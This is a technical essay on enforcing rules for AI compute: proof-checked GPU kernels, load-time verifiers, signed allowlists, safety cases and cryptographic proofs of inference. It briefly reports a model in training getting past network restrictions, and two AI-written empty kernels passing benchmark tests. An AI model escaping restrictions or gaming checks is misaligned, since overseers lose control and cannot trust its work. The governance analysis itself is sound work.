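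Browne and colleagues reason about 32-bit numbers, so their system is strict. It rejected a kernel for returning −0 where the reference returned +0. For functions such as the exponential, which it doesn't define, the system only checks that both programs apply the same function to the same values. It assumes that the function behaves identically wherever the two programs run.

Rounding hardly matters for a rule about which memory a job may write to, as long as the rounded numbers never determine an address. Concurrency is a more serious gap. The three tutorial kernels that Volta rejected relied on groups of 32 threads running in step, which NVIDIA's software later stopped guaranteeing. In one standard set of tests, KernelArmor detected all 14 races between threads of a single launch, but it can't yet analyse the other nine, which involved several kernels, several GPUs, or the CPU and GPU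 together. It therefore couldn't analyse a race on the example server in which the host copied new data over the weights while a kernel was reading them. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues planted synchronization faults in working kernels, and RESOLVE's tests caught 92 of 143. Most of the faults they missed didn't affect the output, but 20 were conflicts within a group of 32 threads, where the tests couldn't change the timing.

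These projects also don't quite produce the kind of certificate a gate needs. VerCors relies on Z3, a large automated solver, and reports a verdict. A gate would have to trust that verdict or rerun the whole chain of software, and either way it would rely on far more code than a 300-line checker. Lean comes closer because a small core program checks each completed proof, but Browne and colleagues still trust an automated solver for the steps it can settle by itself. They point to another project that turns such a solver's results into proofs Lean can check.

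### Who would write the proofs

Writing proofs about software by hand took too much work for all but a few programs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped AI would change this, citing an OpenAI system that had automatically proved 56.5 percent of the theorems in the MetaMath library in 2020 and a Meta system that had reached 82.6 percent two years later.

Progress on kernels since then supports them, at least for small programs. Browne and colleagues gave two AI models 30 KernelBench problems and up to five valid attempts at each. The models had to write the kernel, prove in Lean that it matched the PyTorch original, and supply the annotations VerCors needed to prove it safe. Claude Opus 5 completed all 30 Lean proofs and passed both Lean and VerCors on 22 problems. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 18 Lean proofs and passed both on 11. On seven of the eight problems Claude failed, its kernels never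 passed VerCors. All seven involved matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a real AI job. On the eighth, Claude passed Lean and VerCors separately but never in the same attempt. Each model had only one run, so the gap between them may be partly luck.

A proof can fail even when the kernel is safe. In one case, Claude's matrix multiplication was already safe, but VerCors couldn't prove that the kernel's reads stayed inside the array. Without changing the code, Claude stated the array sizes and repeated them as loop invariants.

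Having the AI system write the code and the proof together helps a great deal. The KernelArmor team had Claude Opus 4.8 optimize kernels for 11 tasks, with seven separate runs on each. When the model could keep its fastest kernel, proven or not, only 12 of the 77 runs ended with one that KernelArmor could prove safe. When it could keep only proven kernels and received the reason for each rejection, all 77 did. The proven kernels were on average 99 percent as fast. In one run, KernelArmor rejected a kernel because a multiplication would overflow for a batch of 2^27 inputs, and the model fixed it in the next round. The tasks were few and much smaller than a frontier training run, but the result suggests that developers who must pass a proof gate would do better to write new kernels for it than to look for proofs of their old ones.

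The cost per kernel looks manageable. KernelArmor estimates an average of $3.58 in model fees for each program in its large collection, though it did not prove most of them safe. RESOLVE's specifications and proofs took more work, with a median of nearly two hours and 5.5 million input tokens per kernel. Developers might have to repeat this work when they change a kernel, though they could reuse the proofs of unchanged parts.

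### Proving and specifying

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do (which they leave to people), writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. Recent successes are mostly in the last two steps, though some of these projects also let AI write part of the specification.

In KernelArmor, for example, a language model proposes the preconditions, the facts that must be true before a kernel starts. These can determine whether the kernel is proved safe. Without its guard, the vector kernel is still provably safe under the precondition that the host never launches more than 1,000 threads, but the proof doesn't apply to a launch of 1,024. Contradictory preconditions are worse, because any safety property can be proved from a contradiction. Browne and colleagues tell their model to choose the weakest reasonable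 preconditions, but they acknowledge that this instruction doesn't guarantee it will.

Letting engineers choose their own preconditions is harmless when they use a verification tool to find bugs in code they want to work. A producer whose code must pass a gate, however, has a motive to choose convenient preconditions. Necula and Lee's method avoids this problem by having the consumer publish the policy. The gate would likewise have to set the preconditions itself and check at each launch that they hold.

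A specification can also be too weak. Two of the AI-written kernels in the RESOLVE study were empty, yet they passed KernelBench's tests. An empty kernel is memory-safe, has no races and always finishes, so it would satisfy a policy that required only those three properties. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues therefore require specifications that determine the output exactly. The agent writes each one from the trusted reference without seeing the new kernel, and the researchers inspected the specifications for all 11 proven kernels by hand. Browne and colleagues translate the PyTorch program into a specification automatically, which removes the AI's discretion but still relies on a person having written the right PyTorch program.

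The weight rule on the example server would be short by comparison. In VerCors's terms, the policy could give every thread permission to read the weights and no thread permission to write to them. Any kernel that might write to them would then fail verification, just as one that might cause a data race would. An AI system could supply the proof for each kernel, though the gate would still have to check addresses at every launch.

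## What checking would cost in performance

A checker has to examine a proof about a kernel only once, however often the kernel runs. Suppose a kernel contains one write instruction, 1,024 threads execute it, and the host launches the kernel a million times. A load-time checker checks that instruction once, while a check on every write would run about a billion times and take time from the job each time.

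In 1996, Necula and Lee compared checking a program's proof once, before it runs, with checking the program as it runs. They tested four packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions on a 175-megahertz computer. Checking each proof took between 0.78 and 2.35 milliseconds, and the filters then ran at full speed. The usual method at the time, interpreting each filter and checking its memory accesses as they happened, was about ten times slower. The proven filters also ran about 25 percent faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code.

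The proof for one packet filter took 1.71 milliseconds to check. Compared with the interpreted version, the filter recovered that time after 1,200 packets, which implies a saving of about 1.4 microseconds per packet. Compared with fault isolation, it needed 28,000 packets. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so the filter recovered the checking time in about one second in the first case and 28 seconds in the second.

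A producer who can't find a proof can add a run-time check that makes the proof easier but slows the code somewhat. Necula and Lee never had to add one.

### Load-time checkers in everyday use

Java, WebAssembly and Linux all check untrusted code before running it, though none of them requires a full proof.

Java programs arrive as bytecode, instructions for an idealised machine. Java's verifier checks, among other things, that a program never uses a number as if it were a reference to an object. The verifier once had to work out the type of every value itself, which was slow for code with many branches. Since Java 6, compilers have recorded the types at particular instructions in the file, so the verifier only has to confirm them, as p0intman explains in an online course. These records are in effect a small certificate. A draft specification from OpenJDK (2022) mentions a fallback for one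 older file version, in which the verifier works out the types itself.

Chung (2009), in *Startup Improvement with -Xverify:none*, turned verification off and estimated that verifying in advance could shorten startup by 8 to 13 percent. Startup time hardly matters for a program that runs for a month, though it does for one that runs for a second.

WebAssembly is a compact code format for web browsers. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) describes its validation as efficient and its run-time overhead as low to none. The browser checks types in a single pass, so checking time grows in proportion to the program's length. Validation can't rule out every bad address, so the browser still has to catch accesses outside the program's memory at run time. Both WebAssembly and Java reject some harmless programs, such as one with a type error on a branch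 that never runs.

The eBPF verifier in Linux has a harder job because programs arrive without a certificate, so it has to establish their safety itself. It follows the paths through a program and tracks which values each register could hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports average verification times of 20.8 milliseconds for Linux's own tests and 173.7 milliseconds for tests from Cilium, a networking and security system.

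The number of paths can double at every branch, so the verifier stops after checking a million instructions. *SafeBPF* (2024) reports that it accepts programs of at most 4,096 instructions from users without special privileges. Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a safe program with 18 successive two-way branches, giving 2^18 (262,144) paths. The verifier reached its million-instruction limit and rejected the program, even though all 18 branches were in a section that could never run. An improved verifier detected this and accepted the program after checking 10 instructions. The improvement increased checking time by an average of 1.5 percent across the two collections.

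A gate that receives proofs would avoid this search.

### From checking time to overhead

If the accelerators sit idle while the checker works, the cost of checking at load time is

*overhead = (checking time per load × number of loads) / running time*

Suppose a training job uses 500 kernels and each takes 2 seconds to check, more than ten times the Cilium average. Checking them all takes 1,000 seconds, which adds 0.04 percent to a 30-day run. If the software instead produces 5 changed kernels every 10 minutes, checking takes 10 seconds out of every 600, an overhead of 1.7 percent. A separate processor could reduce this by checking new kernels while the accelerators keep running the old ones.

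Restarts make caching important. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. If a gate rechecked 500 kernels after each one, at 2 seconds apiece, the checks would take about 10 percent of the 54 days. The gate could instead keep a list of the hashes of approved binaries and look them up after a restart. It would have to protect this list, since anyone who could add a hash to it could run a kernel without a proof. It would also have to recheck kernels when the specification changed or a driver upgrade produced new binaries.

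Java has a similar cache, which stores classes in a form that loads faster. Chung found that it shortened startup by 4.5 to 18.5 percent, and that about half of the reduction came from not parsing the classes again.

Just-in-time compilation, which produces kernels while the job runs, is harder to accommodate. A compiler may produce a separate kernel for each input size because a kernel built for one size can be faster. If prompts can have up to 4,000 tokens and each length needs its own kernel, checking all the kernels at 2 seconds each takes more than two hours. Rounding every prompt up to a multiple of 250 tokens leaves 16 sizes and 32 seconds of checking, but the chip then wastes time on padding. Alternatively, one proof can cover every length by treating the length as a variable. The proof about the guarded list-adding kernel, for example, works just as well with n in place of 1,000.

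An average overhead of 1.7 percent may be acceptable over a month, but a customer whose prompt is the first to need a new kernel would have to wait 2 seconds for the check. Checking would also slow down compilers that try many versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, because each version would need a check before the compiler could time it on the accelerator.

### The cost of a check at every launch

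Load-time checking can't enforce the whole weight rule on the example server, because the host chooses each kernel's output address at launch. Enforcing the whole rule would therefore add work to every launch, as confidential computing also does, and that technology is the closest comparison that has been measured. It encrypts a job's data and commands so that the machine's operator can't read or alter them, but it doesn't check whether the job is safe.

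In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, measured how much confidential computing slows NVIDIA's B200. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They also wrote a synthetic program that imitates one step of a language model's text generation with about 181 kernel launches. When the kernels were launched separately, confidential mode increased the step's time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the whole step was recorded as a CUDA graph, which the host can start with one command, the time rose from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds, or less than 4 percent.

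Asad and Grunseid conclude that the extra time is about 12 microseconds per submission. This fits their test of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. It doesn't fully explain their synthetic test, where 181 launches at 12 microseconds account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 extra milliseconds.

If the gate took 1 microsecond to check the addresses at each launch, 181 checks would add about 7 percent to the 2,644-microsecond step. If it instead approved the recorded graph with its addresses fixed, it could check once and then allow any number of repeats. But real software often can't record the whole step as one graph. vLLM, for example, splits its graphs at every attention layer and still makes about 185 submissions per step.

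### Keeping a log

Launch rates also determine how fast the log grows in Petrie and Aarne's dynamic method, where the guarantee processor records each operation as it happens. They assume that an accelerator runs 10 kernels a second and that each takes 1 kilobyte to describe. One accelerator would then generate 10 kilobytes a second, and 100,000 would generate 1 gigabyte a second. A million would generate 10 gigabytes a second, which is too fast for a single solid-state drive to write the complete log.

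The assumed rate of 10 launches a second looks far too low. Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test made 181 launches in 2,644 microseconds, or about 68,000 a second. At that rate and 1 kilobyte per launch, 100,000 accelerators would generate almost 7 terabytes of data a second. Training usually involves larger batches, so its kernels last longer and the rate should be lower. But the average kernel would have to run for a tenth of a second to bring the rate down to 10 launches a second.

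Recorded graphs can bring the log back to roughly the estimated size. At 2,500 microseconds per step, an accelerator repeats its graph 400 times a second. If the log describes the graph once and then records only a 32-byte hash for each repeat, it grows by 12.8 kilobytes a second. The log would also need entries showing which data each repeat used.

Checking some rules takes much less information. Petrie and Aarne would total the FLOP behind a result by storing 28 bytes for each accelerator that contributed, or about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators.

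### Encrypting the traffic

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the data that leaves a flexHEG enclosure. They allow 75 operations per byte, 50 to encrypt it and 25 to authenticate it, and compare the total with the chip's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second:

*share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)*

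The paper calculates about 3 percent for NVLink, the direct connection between accelerators, which carries 900 gigabytes a second. It calculates about 11 percent for memory traffic of 3 terabytes a second, and about 0.5 percent for PCIe, the connection toward the wider network. The printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result fits the 128 gigabytes a second given for PCIe elsewhere in the paper.

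These are order-of-magnitude estimates of computing power, and they don't translate directly into lost speed. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption without using the accelerator's computing power, but communication might still slow down. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting NVLink on B200s reduced the bandwidth for copies between chips by 11 to 18 percent. Small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every chip, they report a loss of about 10 percent, although the drop in their figures, from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, is 16 percent.

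The placement of the enclosure therefore affects performance. If one enclosure held all eight of the example server's accelerators, the NVLink traffic would stay inside it and might not need encryption.

### Measured overhead and tolerable cost

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an additional cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required the system, and 20 percent if it had high-level support.

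Confidential computing gives some idea of whether protected hardware could meet these targets. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of two language models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. At fixed request rates, confidential computing reduced throughput by 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides by the lower, confidential figure. Users also waited 21.8 and 27.8 percent longer for the first token.

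| Test | Source | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one H100 | Wang and colleagues | 15.0–17.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Inference on one B200, software as shipped | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Inference on one B200, patched software | Asad and Grunseid | Usually under 1% |
| Inference on eight B200s, patched software, answers of 2,048 tokens | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% |
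| The same, with answers of 256 tokens | Asad and Grunseid | About 14% |
| Training on eight B200s, 16-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid | About 10–13% |
| Training on eight B200s, 8-bit numbers, dense model | Asad and Grunseid | Each step takes 24% longer |

Much of the variation comes from software. In confidential mode, the shipped software made the GPU wait while each new token travelled back to the host. The patches move that transfer to a separate worker so computation can continue. Wang and colleagues didn't profile their system closely enough to identify the cause of their losses, so the difference between the H100 and B200 results is weak evidence about the chips.

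Well-tuned inference can meet the 5 percent target and sometimes the 1 to 2 percent target. Training on eight chips exceeds both, because the chips exchange so much encrypted data. The performance loss for frontier training is unknown. Frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara and colleagues, but Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. Confidential mode on their system also blocks direct transfers between the network card and GPU memory, so data bound for another server has to go through the CPU. Petrie and Aarne's preferred gate is a network card that reads the accelerators' memory, and they acknowledge that NVIDIA might have to modify confidential mode to allow this.

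This overhead would add to that of checking the proofs. Cryptographic proofs that a chip performed a computation correctly are a separate source of overhead and, for large models, a much greater one.

Loading weights also slows down. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfers from the host to the GPU fell from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes a second. At those speeds, a 100-gigabyte model takes 29 seconds to load instead of 2. The weights then stay on the GPU, so this is another delay that a long job has only once.

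### Proof writing and false refusals

People also have to spend time satisfying a checker. Necula and Lee's prover generated a proof for a packet filter in 5 to 10 seconds unless it got stuck, in which case a programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. The prover kept these facts, and before long it could handle most practical filters unaided. Necula and Lee still considered automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to widespread use. AI systems have since made proofs much easier to write, at least for small kernels.

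Getting a safe program past a checker can take more work than writing it. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that programmers had made to eBPF projects after the verifier refused safe programs. In 27 of these changes, they split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one system, BMC, had to split their code into seven linked programs.

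Compilers can also cause a verifier to reject correct code. The Rex study found that many eBPF programs pass the verifier only if they are compiled at a particular optimization level. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an example of a program that reads a number, adds 1 and keeps the last bit. The source code is correct, but without optimization the compiler turns it into instructions that the verifier rejects. The error message shows where the verifier stopped, but the problem is often earlier in the program. The programmer has to work out from a long log which fact the verifier needed and where it could no longer prove it. Developers of AI software could face the same problem whenever they upgrade a compiler.

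A false refusal can also stop a system that people depend on. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an incident in which the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. If an AI developer's accelerators sit idle for an hour, the developer loses 0.14 percent of a 30-day run, more than three times what checking all 500 kernels took in the earlier example. The loss rises to 3.3 percent if they sit idle for a full day.

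Operators could avoid many of these stoppages by running a copy of the checker on an ordinary computer before the job starts. This wouldn't help with kernels compiled during the run. Disputing a refusal could also be difficult, because a developer may not want to reveal the job. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead build a small, compliant example that triggers the same error.

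Making a checker more permissive has risks. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct, and a bug could let a malicious program through. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2021) proposed freezing the part of the verifier inside Linux and having applications supply proofs that a checker in Linux would validate. Programmers could then use better tools to prove that a program the verifier had refused was safe, without waiting for changes to the verifier.

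## Approval by signature compared with proof

A developer whose safe program keeps failing the checker could instead ask an authority to sign the program. The approved programs form a signed allowlist, and the chip runs only those programs.

The authority starts by creating two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the manufacturer stores the public key in every chip. When the operator of the example server submits a workload, the authority examines it, computes a hash of the kernels, host program and weights, and uses the private key to sign the hash. The signature is σ. When the job arrives, the chip computes a hash h of what it actually received and runs the job only if

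*verify(public key, h, σ) = accept*

The check fails if anyone has changed the files since the approval. The chip doesn't have to analyze the program, so the check works equally well for a calculator and a language model. It doesn't cover the customers' prompts, which arrive after the approval.

Secure Boot, which many devices use for firmware, works the same way. A signature stays valid forever, so an owner could reinstall an old, signed version with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne note that some devices prevent this with rollback protection, which keeps a version number in secure memory and accepts only firmware with a higher one. Secure Boot is therefore good evidence that a chip can enforce an allowlist, at least against people who can't tamper with the hardware. But a manufacturer signs its own firmware, whereas the authority would have to understand other people's programs.

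### Changing one line

In the kernel that adds two lists of 1,000 numbers, thread t of block b handles position i = 256b + t and proceeds only if i is less than 1,000. If the operator edits the line that writes the result so that it doubles each sum, the binary's hash changes and the chip won't run the job until the authority signs again. But the kernel still writes to the same memory locations, so if the compiler changes nothing else, the verification condition for memory safety is the same and the old proof still works.

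Now suppose the operator edits the guard instead, so that a thread proceeds if i is at most 1,000. The condition becomes

*if 256b + t ≤ 1,000, then 0 ≤ 256b + t < 1,000*

This is false for the thread at position 1,000, which would write past the end of the list, so the old proof fails and no new one can exist. With an allowlist, both edits produce a new hash, and the chip's safety depends on whether a reviewer notices that "<" has become "≤".

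A stricter specification would also catch the first edit. If it required the job to conform to a declared architecture, doubling the sums would break the proof of conformity, and the operator would have to undo the edit or declare a different architecture.

How much the authority must re-sign after an edit depends on how it grouped the files. If one signature covers all 500 kernels in a job, editing one kernel invalidates the approval of all of them, although reviewers can concentrate on what changed. If each kernel has its own signature, the authority re-signs only the edited one, but the operator could combine approved kernels in ways that nobody reviewed, such as using matrix multiplications approved for inference to train a model. Separate proofs about each kernel don't rule out such combinations either.

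| Change | Signed allowlist | Proof of the weight rule |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel writes a different value to the same place | New signature | The old proof usually still works |
| A kernel computes its addresses differently | New signature | New proof |
| A driver upgrade produces new binaries from the same PTX | New signature if the authority signed the binaries | New proof if the old one was about the binaries |
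| The operator switches to another model of the same size | New signature | No new kernel proofs, but the specification must name the new weights |
| The authority tightens the rule | It must review and withdraw old approvals | The gate must check every job against the new rule |

Speed matters when software produces kernels as it runs. The job in the earlier example that changed 5 kernels every 10 minutes would change 720 a day. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each, that one job would require 45 people working eight-hour days. The AI agents in the RESOLVE study needed nearly two hours to prove a typical kernel correct, so about 60 of them would have to run around the clock to keep up. The weight rule should be easier to prove, because the proofs in that study covered the kernel's whole output.

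### Stolen keys and flawed specifications

A thief who obtains the authority's private key can approve any workload, and every chip that trusts the key will run it. The authority then has to install a new public key on all those chips and re-sign the legitimate workloads.

A flawed specification usually does less immediate damage than a stolen key, because a job that uses the loophole must still satisfy every other clause. But people can exploit the loophole without stealing anything. For example, anyone who reads the earlier rule against overwriting the named model's weights could realise that it permits training a copy. Fixing the flaw means publishing a better rule and rechecking the proofs. A bug in the checker can be as bad as a stolen key if it lets an attacker pass off nonsense as a proof.

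Requiring several signatures helps protect against theft of a signing key. Petrie and Aarne propose that updates to a flexHEG device's rules need approval from k of n named parties. Their sample code hashes the update, skips signatures from parties that are not on the list or have already been counted, and verifies the rest until it finds k valid ones, at which point it accepts the update. They suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a set range. Ideally, the signatures would also withstand attacks by quantum computers.

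A thief now needs k keys, but any n − k + 1 parties can block an update. If seven of ten parties must sign, four refusals are enough. Even if nobody refuses, seven signatures would be unobtainable about 1.3 percent of the time if each party were unavailable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If all ten had to sign, the figure would be 65 percent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, particularly for theft, because the parties might all keep their keys in the same flawed product.

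Secret approvals are another risk. Petrie and Aarne observe that a party can easily prove that it signed something by showing the signature. Proving that it did not sign something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key. A government with signing power could therefore approve a forbidden job for itself without its rivals knowing. If the gate required a proof, the government's own job would need one too.

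Signatures are also worse for secrecy, because reviewers normally have to see what they approve. A checker on the chip can read a program without showing it to anyone. Petrie and colleagues describe a partial remedy for models, in which a flexHEG device could run an evaluator's tests on a developer's model and reveal only the result. The evaluator wouldn't see the weights, and the developer wouldn't see the tests. Researchers have built a prototype of this using existing confidential computing. An authority could use the test result to approve the hash of a model it had never seen.

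Withdrawing an approval is difficult because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block a message to stop. Reliable withdrawal therefore requires approvals that expire, like operating licences. Proofs have the same problem, because a proof against an old specification remains correct and the owner can keep that specification by refusing updates, unless the chip eventually requires them.

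### Certificates like those of websites

One informal proposal would have GPUs refuse to load a model's weights unless a compliance authority had certified the model, as browsers expect websites to have certificates. The authority's job would be harder than that of a website certificate issuer. An ordinary website certificate confirms only that a public key belongs to whoever controls a domain name, so a fraudulent shop can get one as easily as an honest one. The issuer can check this automatically, but there is no comparable test of whether a model is safe.

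The proposal's fallback is to certify only that the weights are the ones the developer originally published, which hashes are well suited to checking. A GPU would then reject a model that someone had retrained to remove its safeguards, but it would also reject harmless versions made by researchers and hobbyists. The suggested concession is to apply the requirement only to dangerously capable models.

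That concession creates a difficulty, because changing one weight gives a model a new hash, so a hash lookup won't identify an altered version of a dangerous model. The GPU would need another way to determine whether an unknown model is exempt. Size is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. The proposal would also put the check in NVIDIA's driver, which is one of the easiest places for an operator to bypass it.

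### Approvals that nobody can withdraw

Petrie and colleagues consider making some approvals permanent. A flexHEG device whose rules or licence had expired would fall back on a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. This ruleset would always allow certain work, so whoever issued the licences would have less power over the chips' owners. It might allow work on small clusters, because they couldn't do anything very dangerous. On larger clusters, the device would still run "irrevocably allowed workloads", which are jobs that authorities had signed as safe. These might include a particular model with set safeguards, or a common scientific simulation.

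If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips meant for inference could run without a licence. Owners might apply for one only if they wanted to develop new models. This would be ideal for the operator of the example server, who wants to run a single named model.

But as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, people may not discover a model's full dangers until long after its release. Users might bypass its safeguards, or someone might connect it to tools that let it do things the reviewers never tested. The authority could stop approving similar models, but it couldn't withdraw an approval already given. Loopholes in the baseline ruleset would also be hard to close, because nobody could reliably force owners to update it. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states could undermine an international ruleset if each could grant itself permanent approvals.

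The objection to permanent approval applies to proofs as well as signatures, because a proof that the weights never change stays valid whatever people later learn about the model. Whether people can change the rule afterward matters more than whether the accelerator requires a signature or a proof. Permanent approval seems defensible for a weather simulation, whose uses are narrow, but much less so for a general-purpose language model.

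### Signing the rules and proving the rest

A gate could combine signatures and proofs. In the rule *check(W, C, S)*, the chip would first confirm that k of n parties had signed the specification S, then check the proof C that workload W satisfies it. People would review one specification instead of 720 kernels a day, and developers could keep their programs private. In Petrie and Aarne's update process, stakeholders similarly approve the rules and the device applies them, although its tests need not be proofs. Someone who stole k keys could still replace S with a rule that allowed everything, so the keys would need as much protection as under approval by signature alone.

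The example server could instead combine a signature for the model with proofs for the kernels. Nobody can prove that the named model's answers are harmless, so the authority would test the model and sign the hash of its weights. If the operator edited a kernel, the gate might need a new proof, but the authority wouldn't have to sign anything. If the operator switched to another model of the same size, the authority would have to test and sign it, but the proofs about the kernels would remain valid.

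Petrie and Aarne use a similar combination to count the FLOP that went into a model. A developer could evade the count by feeding in the results of an earlier job as ordinary data. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data to judge where it came from and vouch for its hash, while the devices do the arithmetic.

### Safety cases before training

AI companies have begun to set conditions on training, but people decide whether a run has met them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably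 safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

A safety case can include evidence that a proof checker can't use, such as the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. The AI developer Anthropic considers it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's real-world safety mathematically. It would instead like a clear argument that people can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. But the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that nobody can yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. One open question is how to specify the main claim, so replacing the proof with an argument still leaves the specification missing.

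OpenAI's procedure is meant to make the reviewers hard to fool. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run, which makes this an n-of-n signature rule. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause all the affected runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that completing everything on their list would amount to a safety case for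 sufficiently advanced AI.

People had already stopped some training on their own judgement. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. After a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The company has since built a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job's code, but it still belongs to OpenAI.

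By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to public release. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

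A chip could in principle enforce an approval decision based on a safety case. Petrie and colleagues mention a rule under which a particular training run would start only if an authority had signed it. The authority could sign because the safety case persuaded it, and the chip would check the signature without evaluating the argument. The signature could cover the starting weights, code and data, but not the finished model, because training changes the weights. The finished model would need its own review.

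OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has not settled who would enforce these common thresholds, how they would do it, or what governments should do. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The perplexity scores it has published for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

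## Proving what a chip actually computed

A proof that the approved kernels never overwrite a model's weights applies to the kernels' code. It doesn't show that the example server ran that code, or which weights and prompts it used. The host could have launched other code, loaded a smaller model or returned stored answers. A defective chip could have executed the right instructions and produced the wrong results. To rule these out, a gate needs evidence that a particular run executed the approved code correctly on the specified data and produced the reported output.

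Such evidence doesn't exist until the run has produced something, so the gate has to withhold something the operator still wants. It could keep each answer, or the weights from a training run, encrypted and release the decryption key only after checking the evidence. Or it could release the results and refuse the next job if the evidence for the last one is missing. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have this kind of control so that it can enforce a rule without destroying the chip. Holding back every answer makes customers wait for the check. Checking once a day removes the wait, but a dishonest operator gets a day of forbidden work before the gate closes.

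### Proving a single answer

For inference, the claim to prove is

*y = F(W, x, r)*

where y is the answer, W the weights, x the prompt and r a seed for the model's random choices. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that the operator must not be able to choose the seed. A cryptographic proof can convince the gate that the equation holds without the gate having to rerun the model.

The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint, like a hash, but the operator can later prove facts about the weights without revealing all of them. If an authority has approved the model, the gate compares this fingerprint with the approved one.

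Most of the remaining work concerns matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets the gate verify such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator claims that multiplying the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and adding the results gives 70. Two bits, u and v, are enough to number the four positions, and the lists then become formulas:

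*a(u, v) = 1 + 2u + v*

*b(u, v) = 5 + 2u + v*

The operator adds up the products for v = 0 and v = 1, leaves u as a variable, and sends the gate the result:

*p(u) = 8u² + 28u + 17*

The gate checks that p(0) + p(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. It then picks a random value for u, say 3, and calculates p(3) = 173. The operator now has to justify 173, and sends

*q(v) = a(3, v) × b(3, v) = v² + 18v + 77*

The gate checks that q(0) + q(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, picks a random v, say 10, and calculates q(10) = 357. Finally, the operator uses the commitments to prove that a(3, 10) = 17 and b(3, 10) = 21, and 17 × 21 = 357, which matches q(10).

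If the true sum is 70 and the operator claims 71, the operator has to send a false p. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random u will almost certainly expose the difference. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, and Solberg's system draws its random values for these checks from about 2^124 possibilities. The method needs one round per bit of an entry's index, so lists of 4,096 entries take 12 rounds. The operator's software can also derive the random values from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the operator can build the proof without interacting with the gate.

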